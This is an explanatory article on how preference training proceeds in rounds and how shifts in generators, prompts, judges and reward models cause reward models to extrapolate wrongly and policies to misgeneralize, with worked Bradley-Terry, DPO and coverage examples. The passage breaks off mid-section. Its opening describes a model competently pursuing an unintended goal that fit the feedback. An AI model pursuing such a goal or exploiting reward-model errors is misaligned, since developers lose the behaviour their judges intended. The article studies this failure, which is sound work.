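# Distribution shift between rounds of preference data as a source of misgeneralization

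## How preference training works in rounds

Preference training methods adjust a language model using judgements about which of two responses is better. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI credited for ChatGPT. After pretraining, a language model only continues the text it receives. Developers first teach it to answer questions by showing it written examples, then use preferences to shape qualities that are hard to state as a rule, such as tact or the right amount of detail. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference training as one of several stages in current practice, alongside training on mathematics and other tasks where a program can check the answer. According to Lambert, comparisons are attractive because people and AI judges find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to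 write a good one.

Each preference judgement is about particular responses, usually written by a model. Training changes how the model writes, so existing judgements may describe responses it now seldom gives. This is a *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the data a system learned from and the data it is later given. Such a shift can make the model less accurate. It can also lead to *misgeneralization*, which is harder to spot. The model competently pursues an unintended goal that happened to fit the feedback, and the difference shows only in conditions the feedback didn't cover.

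### One round, step by step

A round begins with a prompt. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early and detailed account from the AI company Anthropic, describes one such procedure. A paid crowdworker types a message asking for help with some task, sees two possible replies and picks the better one, and the conversation continues from there. The prompt, the two replies and the pick make up one comparison. The model that wrote the replies is the *generator*.

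A preference label only compares two replies. Lambert points out that both may be wrong, in which case the preferred reply is just the less wrong one. Some developers also ask annotators how strong their preference is. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators for Meta's Llama 2 chat models chose among four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

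Training a model calls for scores on far more responses than people can read, so developers fit a *reward model* to stand in for the judges. This is usually a copy of the language model with its final layer replaced, so that it returns a single number for a prompt and a response instead of predicting the next word. The link between these numbers and the judges' picks is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

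P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a judge will choose A about 73% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's actual choice, which is about 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimize the average loss over the whole dataset.

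The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same 73%, and the reward model learns only these differences. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions predict identical preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore can't show which answer is better. A reward model also returns a number for any text, including text unlike anything in the comparisons, and the number doesn't indicate whether the text resembles them.

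The last step trains the *policy*, the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Meta's developers used a simpler variant for the earlier Llama 2 versions. They sampled many responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score and fine-tuned the model on it. Both methods produce *new samples* from the current policy but no *new judgements* from people, because the scores come from a reward model trained on already collected human comparisons.

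If the score were all that counted, the policy could drift towards any text that the reward model happened to rate highly. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The *reference policy* is normally the model before this training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. It is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely a response is now than under the reference policy, averaged over the policy's responses and measured in nats. A response that has become 20 times more likely contributes about 3 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.3 points at β = 0.1. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

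The penalty, though, depends only on how far the policy moves from the reference model, so it discourages a change for the better as much as an equally improbable change for the worse. It also constrains the policy only weakly when β is small. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales, so at β = 0.1 a one-point advantage in score raises the odds of one response over another by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The factor is the same whether the judges would have endorsed that point or the reward model got it wrong.

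The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, but the reward model was trained on responses from the generator. If the reference policy and the generator are the same model, staying close to the reference also keeps the policy close to the judged responses, but this may not hold if the comparisons came from another source.

### Training on the comparisons directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy just described and runs it backwards. If the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by e^(r/β), then the reward can be read off from the two policies:

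r(x, y) = β × log[policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)] + β × log Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences within a prompt, so it cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × log[policy(A) / reference(A)] − β × log[policy(B) / reference(B)]).

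Developers can now fit the policy to the comparisons the same way they would fit a reward model. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the policy's implied scores rank the rejected response higher. To match the 73% preference for A in the earlier example at β = 0.1, the policy has to raise the odds of A over B by the same factor of 22,000 relative to the reference policy.

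The policy generates no responses during this process. DPO in its original form is therefore an *offline* method, meaning it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and the origin of those comparisons matters a good deal. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the responses as the reference policy when it is available. When it is not available for a public dataset, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use that as the reference to reduce the mismatch. The substitute only approximates the generator, because it imitates the preferred responses and not the rejected ones.

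### From one round to the next

Developers rarely stop after one round, because a reward model trained on the starting model's responses faces a large distribution shift when it scores responses from a very different policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first papers to apply preference training to language models, described this problem. It proposed to keep sampling from the current policy, send the samples to human labellers and retrain the reward model.

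Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, number the cycle in a way that is convenient to keep. Policy 0 is the model before any preference training. Round k then runs as follows:

1. Policy k−1 writes two responses to each prompt.
2. Judges compare them, which gives dataset k.
3. The developers combine dataset k with some or all of the earlier datasets.
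4. They train reward model k on the result.
5. They train policy k against reward model k.

The generator of round k is normally the policy from round k−1, so each dataset contains a different population of responses. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic divided their comparisons into three sets by how the replies were produced. In the first set, with about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, the replies came from a language model not yet trained on preferences. For the second, with 52,000, the same model typically wrote 16 candidate replies, and a reward model trained on the first set chose which ones to show. The third set, with 22,000, came from a succession of RLHF policies that the team updated roughly every week for about five weeks. Annotators might choose between a muddled answer and a clear one in the first set, but between two polished answers in the third.

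Each round can train a new policy from the original parameters instead of continuing from the previous policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a version called periodic RLHF, in which each round draws response pairs from the latest policy, then restarts training from the original parameters on all the comparisons gathered so far. Bai and colleagues also trained a fresh model each time. Only the data carries over between rounds in this setup, so an earlier policy keeps influencing new ones for as long as its comparisons stay in the mixture.

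Comparisons from earlier rounds often stay in the training data for a long time. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) formalizes the process so that every update uses an initial offline dataset and the comparisons from all earlier rounds, and it gives Llama 2 as an example. Meta assembled about 2.9 million comparisons for Llama 2, roughly half of them from public datasets. More than a million came from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, where the answers were written by people rather than a language model.

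### Four things that can change

Preference data can change between rounds in several ways, and a drop in a reward model's accuracy looks much the same whichever change occurred.

The models that generate responses change between rounds, and a single round often uses several. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta ran six rounds for the later Llama 3 models. After each round, Meta gave annotators several models and took the two responses to a prompt from two different ones. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the models behind Meta's social chat characters. There, the alternative responses came either from a pool of policies or from a model prompted to rewrite a reply. Mixing generators adds variety, but it also means that only a modest share of a round's responses may come from the policy that developers are about to train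 further.

The Llama 3 team made prompts more complex as the model improved, focusing on areas where it lagged. Nie and colleagues refreshed their prompts from user traffic, with rules such as a 3% cap on conversations involving any one character. In a dialogue, the prompt includes everything said so far, half of which the generator wrote. A new generator therefore changes the prompts even if users keep asking the same things. Holding the prompts fixed avoids this, but the new policy then learns to reply in conversations that an older model conducted.

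The judges or their guidelines can also change between rounds. Bai and colleagues warn that their pool of crowdworkers changed and probably improved over the project, which complicates any comparison between early and late data. Instructions matter at least as much. Anthropic's workers chose the more helpful reply in ordinary conversations but the more harmful one in *red-teaming*, where they tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the same choice meant opposite things in the two datasets. At Meta, Nie and colleagues revised the annotators' questions in response to new features and observed failures, but always asked whether the reply was a needless refusal and whether it repeated a stock pattern. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the choice of instructions a second layer of arbitrary choice,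 on top of the choice of people, and at the time they knew of no public research into its effects. A new model version or a reworded instruction can also change an AI judge's verdicts.

The reward model can change between rounds even if the other three do not, because developers have to decide what data to train the next one on. The Llama 3 team trained theirs on all the preference data available in each round but used only the latest batches for DPO, so the reward model and the policy learned from different populations of responses. Wolf and colleagues list other options, including averaging the scores of all reward models so far or taking the lowest score. Each reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a policy that scores 3 under this round's model is not necessarily better than one that scored 2 under the last round's.

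Of the four, the generator is the one that preference training is meant to change, so the policy will shift even if a developer keeps the same prompts and judges and freezes the reward model. The datasets that shaped the last policy in a sequence were collected before it existed, so they contain none of its responses, although they may contain similar ones.

Coverage, meaning how well one model's responses represent another's, can vary between kinds of behaviour within a single project. Anthropic's red-teaming data contained 42,000 comparisons of replies from the first model, 2,000 from the version with the reward-model filter, and none from the RLHF policies. Those policies were updated weekly on new judgements of their helpfulness, but nearly everything the reward model had learned about answering harmful requests came from a different model's replies. Coverage was therefore good for helpfulness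 but doubtful for responses to harmful requests, and the total number of comparisons would not have revealed this difference.

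## Which behaviours a set of comparisons covers

Coverage is relative to a policy, so the same comparisons can cover one policy well and another badly. Theorists took the idea from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from data that another policy produced. They have defined it in several ways, which don't always agree.

Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only three possible responses. The generator gives A with probability 0.70, B with 0.29 and C with 0.01, while the new policy gives A and B with probability 0.20 each and C with 0.60. The density ratio of a response is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the generator, which is about 0.29 for A, 0.69 for B and 60 for C. If developers draw both responses in each pair from the generator, 1,000 comparisons will include about 400 of A against B but only about 20 of C against either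 A or B. The new policy gives C 60% of the time, but only those 20 or so comparisons show how C ranks against the other responses.

### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare two definitions based on the density ratio. *Global coverage* requires a single limit on the ratio for every policy, prompt and response:

policy(y | x) / generator(y | x) ≤ C_glo.

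"Every policy" includes one that always gives the same response, and its ratio is one divided by the generator's probability for that response. The generator's rarest response therefore determines C_glo, which is 100 in the example. A real language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) has roughly 10^235 possible responses of 50 tokens. At least one of them must have a probability of about 10^−235 or less, so C_glo is at least about 10^235. No developer could collect enough comparisons to compensate for a value that large. Global coverage is still useful in theory for identifying which training methods depend on it.

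*Local coverage* is a weaker condition that limits the ratio only for policies within a chosen KL divergence of the reference policy. The limit, C_KL, can grow with the chosen divergence. Song and colleagues assume here that the reference policy is also the generator, which isn't always true in practice.

### Why a small KL divergence does not guarantee coverage

Local coverage would be easy to secure if a small KL divergence implied small density ratios. It doesn't, because the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over the new policy's responses. For the three responses above:

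0.20 × ln 0.29 + 0.20 × ln 0.69 + 0.60 × ln 60 ≈ 2.1 nats.

A response that the new policy gives only occasionally has little weight in this average, and the logarithm reduces the effect of a large ratio. If a second policy matches its generator except that one response's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the ratio for that response is 10,000, but it adds only 0.01 × ln 10,000, or about 0.09 nats. According to Song and colleagues, the ratio can be as large as e^(KL/p), where p is the new policy's probability for the response. With a KL divergence of 0.1 nats and a p of one in a hundred, the ratio can reach about 22,000.

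| | Policy that favours C | Policy with one rare response |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the generator | 2.1 nats | 0.08 nats |
| Largest density ratio | 60 | 10,000 |
| Average density ratio | 36 | 101 |
| Share of the policy's responses with a ratio of 1,000 or more | 0% | 1% |
| Expected appearances of the response in 10,000 comparisons | 200 | 0.02 |

The first policy has moved about 26 times as far as the second, measured by KL divergence. Yet judges would have seen C a couple of hundred times, and would almost certainly never have seen the response that the second policy now gives once in a hundred replies.

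The average density ratio, in the third row, drops the logarithm. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prefer it because it measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over. They prove that the average error on a new policy's responses is at most proportional to the product of the error on the generator's responses and the square root of the average density ratio. Apart from an added constant and a scaling factor, this ratio equals the chi-squared divergence, another standard measure of distance between distributions. It ranks the two policies in the opposite order from the KL divergence.

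The fourth row comes from *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studies whether pretraining produces a model that gives good responses often enough for later stages to find them. Its *coverage profile* is the share of responses whose ratio exceeds some threshold N, and the same calculation works for a policy and a generator. The KL divergence is the mean of the log ratio, while the profile describes the tail of its distribution. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse.

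They also prove that the share above N is at most KL / (ln N − 1). For the second policy and a threshold of 1,000, this bound is 1.4%, not far above the true 1%. A small KL divergence therefore limits how often a policy gives badly covered responses, but it gives very little information about how badly covered they are. Whether 1% is tolerable depends on the response. A muddled summary once in a hundred replies is a nuisance, while instructions for something dangerous at that rate would be a serious failure.

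### Coverage by features

Density ratios count two answers that differ by a comma as two unrelated behaviours. The problem is worse for long responses, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 100 tokens becomes 10% more likely, the ratio for the whole response is about 13,800. A policy that only rewords its answers can therefore look badly covered, even if judges would see nothing new in them.

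*Feature coverage* avoids this by describing each response with a list of numbers φ(x, y), which might record its length, its tone or whether it cites a source. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, summarize how a policy's responses vary with a covariance matrix:

V(policy) = average of (φ − mean φ)(φ − mean φ)ᵀ.

Here the mean runs over the policy's responses to the same prompt. Subtracting it suits preference data, since a feature that all responses to a prompt share cancels out of every comparison. The generator covers the policy with constant k if

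V(policy) ≼ k × V(generator).

The symbol ≼ means that the inequality holds for every weighted combination of features. For each combination, the policy's responses may vary at most k times as much as the generator's.

If judges care only about length, and A, B and C have lengths of 0, 1 and 0.5, the variance of length is 0.21 under the generator and 0.10 under the new policy. So k is about 0.5, even though the density ratio for C is 60. The hundreds of judgements on A and B are enough to estimate how much judges like length, which determines the value of C. If judges also care about sources and only C cites one, the variance of that feature is 0.0099 under the generator and 0.24 under the policy, so k is at least 24. If the generator never produced C, no finite k would be large enough. Kim and colleagues show that k never exceeds the largest density ratio and may be far smaller.

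Under this definition, a policy that always gives the same response counts as covered whatever that response is, because it has no variance. Kim and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the target policy varies in every direction.

A larger constant k can also increase the number of comparisons needed. Kim and colleagues construct cases in which no method that learns from n comparisons from a fixed generator can push its error below roughly √(k/n), ignoring a factor that depends on the number of features. In these cases, reaching the same accuracy takes 24 times as many comparisons with k = 24 as with k = 1. Collecting fresh comparisons from each updated policy can lower k as training proceeds.

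A set of comparisons can show which of two features judges reward only if the features sometimes vary separately. Suppose half of the generator's answers are accurate and cite a source, while the other half are inaccurate and cite none. Accuracy and citation always vary together, so the comparisons can't show which one the judges were rewarding. A new policy that cites sources for false claims produces a combination that never appeared in the comparisons, though each token it writes may be familiar. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, call the missing condition *latent positivity*: every combination of the features that influence judges must have some chance of appearing in the data. Separating features that are strongly but not perfectly correlated takes a lot of data. One of their examples of correlated features is a formal tone, which tends to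 come with professional topics.

The condition also applies to who is judging. All the definitions so far hold the prompts fixed, but in many datasets the people who write the prompts also judge the replies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and prefer the jargon. Such a dataset could contain thousands of judgements on technical answers but almost none from the lay readers who might receive similar answers later.

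Feature coverage is closer than density ratios to what people mean by covering a behaviour, but it assumes that someone knows the right features. Developers can measure length or citations but may not think to measure the feature that turns out to matter. Chen and colleagues list a "semantic" notion of coverage, based on what a model has learned to represent, as an open problem. As a partial step for reasoning tasks, they suggest comparing only the probabilities of the final answer, ignoring the reasoning before it. Measured this way, coverage can only stay the same or look better, because a model may reach a familiar answer through unfamiliar reasoning. The measure suits cases where only the answer counts, but it would miss a fault in the reasoning.

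### What DPO can do outside the data

Poor coverage harms some training methods more than others. Song and colleagues show this with a case where DPO fits the data but still fails.

There are again three possible responses, but the reference policy, which is also the generator, only ever gives the first two. The best policy only reweights the reference policy's responses, so it never gives the third either. Suppose DPO learns a policy whose implied reward is too low by the same small amount, δ, for both of the first two responses. The difference between their rewards is still correct, so this policy predicts the judges' choices as well as the best policy would. But each of the two responses now has only e^(−δ/β) times its optimal probability, and the third response gets the rest. If β and δ are both 0.1, that factor is e^(−1), or about 0.37, so the policy gives the third response, which no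 judge has seen, about 63% of the time.

The reference policy never gave that response, so the KL divergence is infinite and the training objective, which subtracts it, is minus infinity. Song and colleagues conclude that DPO has no performance guarantee without global coverage.

The proof shows that a disastrous policy is among those that fit the data, not that training will produce it. Real language models also give every response a nonzero probability. If the reference policy gave the third response one time in a million, the penalty at β = 0.1 would be about 0.8 points instead of infinite, and the damage would depend mainly on how bad the response was.

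Something similar happens in real models. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), a study of DPO, used a single prompt and one-token responses such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never". It reports that the probability of the preferred token fell in every run, by between 0.21 and 0.96. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the probability often moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. The comparison constrained the two tokens relative to each other but did not constrain the other tokens.

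Global coverage is also sufficient for DPO. Song and colleagues prove two bounds on how far a trained policy falls short of the best one, up to a constant factor:

- DPO: C_glo × √error
- Online reinforcement learning with a reward model: C_KL × √error

The error is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the generator's responses. For DPO, the learned reward is the one its policy implies. The proof converts an average over new responses into an average over old ones by weighting each response by its density ratio, which introduces the coverage constants. For a pair of responses, the weights can multiply the squared error by up to C², and taking the square root leaves a factor of C. If the typical error is 0.01 points and the constant is 60, the guarantee allows a loss of around 0.6 points.

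Online reinforcement learning needs only the smaller constant because it samples from the current policy. Its KL penalty therefore applies to the responses the policy currently generates, including those that are not in the comparisons. DPO applies its penalty only through the responses in the dataset.

The result also assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded. If they lie between −R and R, the trained policy can't move more than 2R/β nats from the reference policy. Without a bound, the reward model could give the third response an arbitrarily high score, and reinforcement learning would fail just as DPO did. Song and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize scores. DPO's implied reward, by contrast, is the logarithm of a density ratio and has no natural limit.

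The assumption is reasonable, but the bound it gives is loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the policy may move up to 20 nats, and it could multiply a response's probability by as much as e^20, or about 485 million. The guarantee for reinforcement learning can therefore be far too weak to be reassuring, even though it is finite and DPO's may be infinite.

### Keeping the policy near the data

If DPO fails because nothing restrains it on new responses, an explicit restraint should help. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). Each training step computes the ordinary DPO loss on stored comparisons, then samples responses from the current policy and adds a penalty for the KL divergence measured on those samples. Nobody scores the new samples, so the comparisons cover no more behaviour than before, and the penalty only discourages the policy from moving outside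 the behaviour they cover.

The main test was TL;DR, a task in which models summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Song and colleagues trained two sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
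| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

These results are averages over three training runs. The smaller model's win rates varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so its gain is less certain, but the fall in KL divergence is clear at both model sizes. On general chat with Llama 3 8B, DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. HyPO also penalized long answers in that experiment, so the KL term may not explain the whole difference. HyPO took 18 hours to train, compared with 3 for DPO.

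HyPO still did worse on summaries than standard online reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues accept that their theory may not explain all the benefits of online training, and they suggest that a separate reward model might generalize better.

HyPO also relies on KL divergence, so it has the weakness described above. Huang and colleagues' method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), changes the penalty by replacing the logarithm of the density ratio in DPO's formula with the ratio plus its logarithm. This penalizes large ratios much more heavily. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under χPO can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 11, compared with 22,000 under the usual KL penalty.

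DPO's guarantee holds only if the data covers every candidate policy. χPO is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy the data covers, however poorly the data covers the others. It isn't guaranteed to find a better policy that the data leaves out.

Huang and colleagues also compared the two methods on TL;DR, using a Pythia model with one billion parameters. With common settings, β = 0.05 and a single pass over the data, χPO won 56.5% of the time and DPO 55.8%. After four passes, the figures were 48.0% and 38.0%. With β at 0.005 and one pass, they were 50.6% and 14.7%. However, χPO applies a stronger penalty than DPO at the same β, so part of its advantage may come from the strength of the penalty rather than its form. The methods did about equally well at their best settings, and χPO's practical benefit seems to be that its performance drops less when the settings are badly chosen.

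### When training can reach beyond the comparisons

Even so, a policy often can't improve without moving beyond the responses that judges compared, and sometimes the comparisons contain enough information for it to do so correctly.

Song and colleagues give an example with two features and three responses, whose features are [1, 0], [½, ½] and [0, 1]. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights of 1 and 10, so the responses have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make the third response the worst, but the argument needs it to be the best.) The judges compare only the first two responses. A model can learn from their choices that the second response's reward is 4.5 points higher than the first's. The third response differs from the second exactly as the second differs from the first, so its reward must be another 4.5 points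 higher. Both DPO and reinforcement learning can then raise the probability of the unseen third response and lower that of the other two, including the one the judges preferred.

The density ratio for the third response is infinite here because the generator never produces it. Feature coverage is still good. If the generator produces the first two responses equally often, k is at most 4 for any policy.

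A larger simulation gave the same result. Song and colleagues described 100 responses with 16 features and generated 10,000 preferences among the first 50. Both methods raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50. In a second simulation, with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO still raised the probability of responses outside the data, even though it had no information about whether they were good.

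In real language models, training on one response does affect related responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single DPO update on one comparison made the rejected response less likely and made the preferred response, along with responses similar in meaning to it, more likely. Unrelated responses hardly changed. When the training data contained many comparisons, the side effects on similar responses interfered with each other, and the study suggests that this may be one reason preferred responses can lose probability.

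Shared structure can also cause training to pick the wrong reward function, as a counterexample from Huang and colleagues shows. The generator gives response D half the time, responses E and F one time in 2,000 each, and response G otherwise. The only two possible reward functions both assign 0.5 to D and 0 to G, but one assigns 1 to E and 0 to F, and the other reverses these values. There is about a 14% chance that neither E nor F appears in 1,000 comparisons. The two functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one.

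Suppose E is the good response and F is worthless, but the learner has chosen the reward function that favours F. At β = 0.05, the DPO policy produces F about 96% of the time. The probability of D drops from 50% to 4%, although judges preferred D to G more often than not, and the average true reward falls from 0.25 to 0.02. With the same mistaken reward function and β, the χPO policy produces F only about 0.5% of the time and D nearly always. No number of comparisons between D and G could show whether E or F is better, whereas in Song and colleagues' example the comparisons between the first two responses had already determined the value of the third.

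## How a reward model scores behaviours nobody compared

A reward model *extrapolates* when it scores responses unlike any in its training data, and those scores can be badly wrong even if the model fits that data perfectly.

### One dataset, many reward models

Suppose a response is either correct (c = 1) or wrong (c = 0), and its tone is either confident (t = 1) or hesitant (t = 0). People care only about correctness, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward of 2c. In round one, the generator sounds confident exactly when it is correct, so any comparison between two different kinds of answer is between a confident correct answer and a hesitant wrong one. People pick the correct answer 88% of the time, since sigmoid(2) is 0.88.

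A developer fits a reward model that adds a weight for correctness to a weight for tone. The two answers differ in both features, so their scores differ by the sum of the weights. Any weights that add up to 2 reproduce the 88%, such as 0.5 for correctness and 1.5 for tone.

The new policy then writes confident wrong answers and hesitant right ones. The right answer's score minus the wrong answer's is now the correctness weight minus the tone weight, a difference the round-one comparisons did not constrain at all. Under 0.5c + 1.5t, the hesitant right answer scores 0.5 and the confident wrong one scores 1.5. The model predicts that people will prefer the right answer 27% of the time, because sigmoid(−1) is 0.27, but they would still choose it 88% of the time.

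| Reward model | Predicted preference for the right answer, round one | Predicted preference for the right answer, new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2c (human judgement) | 88% | 88% |
| c + t | 88% | 50% |
| 0.5c + 1.5t | 88% | 27% |
| 2t | 88% | 12% |

More comparisons from round one would only make the estimate of the sum of the weights more precise. Held-out comparisons from the same round can't reveal the error either, because all four models make identical predictions on them. If 1% of the held-out pairs instead compared a hesitant right answer with a confident wrong one, 0.5c + 1.5t would agree with the judges 87.3% of the time rather than 88.1%. That difference is smaller than the sampling error with 1,000 held-out pairs, which is about one percentage point.

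In the mathematics items of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, format always coincides with correctness. The correct solution puts its final answer in a typeset box, and the incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats, and accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. The affected model still ranked most pairs correctly, so its scores depended on more than format, but the original test could not have shown that format mattered.

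### What the extrapolation depends on

If the comparisons leave the weights open, something else must settle them, and pretraining is one candidate. A reward model's final layer reads the *hidden representation*, the list of numbers in which the pretrained language model beneath it encodes a prompt and a response. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how a training step on one comparison changes the score of any other response, assuming that only the final layer learns:

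change in score = s × h(other response) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)].

Here h is the hidden representation, s is a positive step size, and the dot is the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. A response's score rises if its representation has a larger dot product with the preferred response's representation than with the rejected one's.

Suppose the language model encodes tone √3 (about 1.7) times as strongly as correctness. Each training step on a round-one comparison then moves the score of a confident wrong answer three times as far as the score of a hesitant right one. If the final layer starts at zero, the score after training is exactly 0.5c + 1.5t, where c is correctness and t is confident tone. No judge rewarded tone, and the three-to-one ratio comes entirely from the representation.

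Real reward models depend on their starting point in a similar way. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. The underlying language models showed the same difference before any preference training.

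The researchers then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama, using identical comparisons and settings. On one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Across runs of different sizes, the gap largely disappeared at roughly 100,000 comparisons. At that size, a similar gap remained between models built on Alibaba's Qwen and those built on either Gemma or Llama. These results show that the same judgements can leave two reward models with different values on questions the judgements hardly cover. They don't show that one model is less accurate, since neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer.

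The way a reward model computes its score also affects how it generalizes. Razin and colleagues trained ordinary reward models and DPO's implicit reward models from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss. In one test, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models kept 100% accuracy, but the implicit ones fell to about 2%, when guessing would give 50%. DPO raises the probability of particular words, and this can lower the probability of other words with the same meaning.

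The ordinary reward models did not win everywhere, as these average accuracies show:

| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | DPO's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
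| Mathematics | Mathematics with different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

An ordinary reward model trained on mathematics was 98.8% accurate on mathematics from another source, but no better than guessing on chat and code. The 98.8% may overstate the model's ability, because it comes from the RewardBench items in which the format reveals the answer. Still, accuracy on one kind of new response does not predict accuracy on another.

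Regularization, meaning an extra term in the training objective that favours some solutions over others, can also settle what the comparisons leave open. Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each training response and added a penalty for scoring the two versions differently:

α × [r(response) − r(paraphrase)]².

Suppose the paraphrases in the two-feature example change the tone but not the correctness. The penalty is then α times the square of the tone weight. The only weights that fit the comparisons with no penalty are 2 for correctness and 0 for tone, which match human judgement. The penalty adds the information that rewording should not matter, so it helps only where that is true.

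In their experiments, edits that should not have changed the ranking lowered a standard reward model's accuracy on chat by 15.3 points, but lowered the regularized model's by only 7.9. Regularization also helped with kinds of edit the model had not been trained on, such as inserted typos. However, it reduced accuracy on unedited chat from 93.6% to 90.5%, and on safety questions the regularized model was slightly worse even after the edits.

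The scores a reward model gives to behaviours nobody compared also depend partly on chance. Training runs can perform equally well on familiar data but differently elsewhere, a problem usually called *underspecification*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that some language models relied on stereotyped associations much more than others, even though the models differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the data.

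Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for the same effect in reward models. They pretrained a language model five times with different seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy. For one model size, the 25 reward models averaged 69.3% accuracy on held-out summary comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. Yet when two of them from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of these differences must have been between responses of nearly equal quality. But reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen responses much lower than the model that chose them did, and reinforcement learning further reduced agreement between the models.

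*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten scoring layers trained on a largely shared model gave the same responses substantially different rewards. A constant offset between the layers' scores did not account for the differences. Such disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because all the models learn from the same comparisons and can share the same mistake.

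### Edits that flip a preference

Reward models can also extrapolate on familiar subjects. A reward model shows *preference instability* if it ranks two responses correctly but reverses the ranking after an edit that would not change people's preference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searched for such edits by finding the words that most affected each score, having GPT-4o replace them with words of similar meaning, and repeating this until the ranking reversed.

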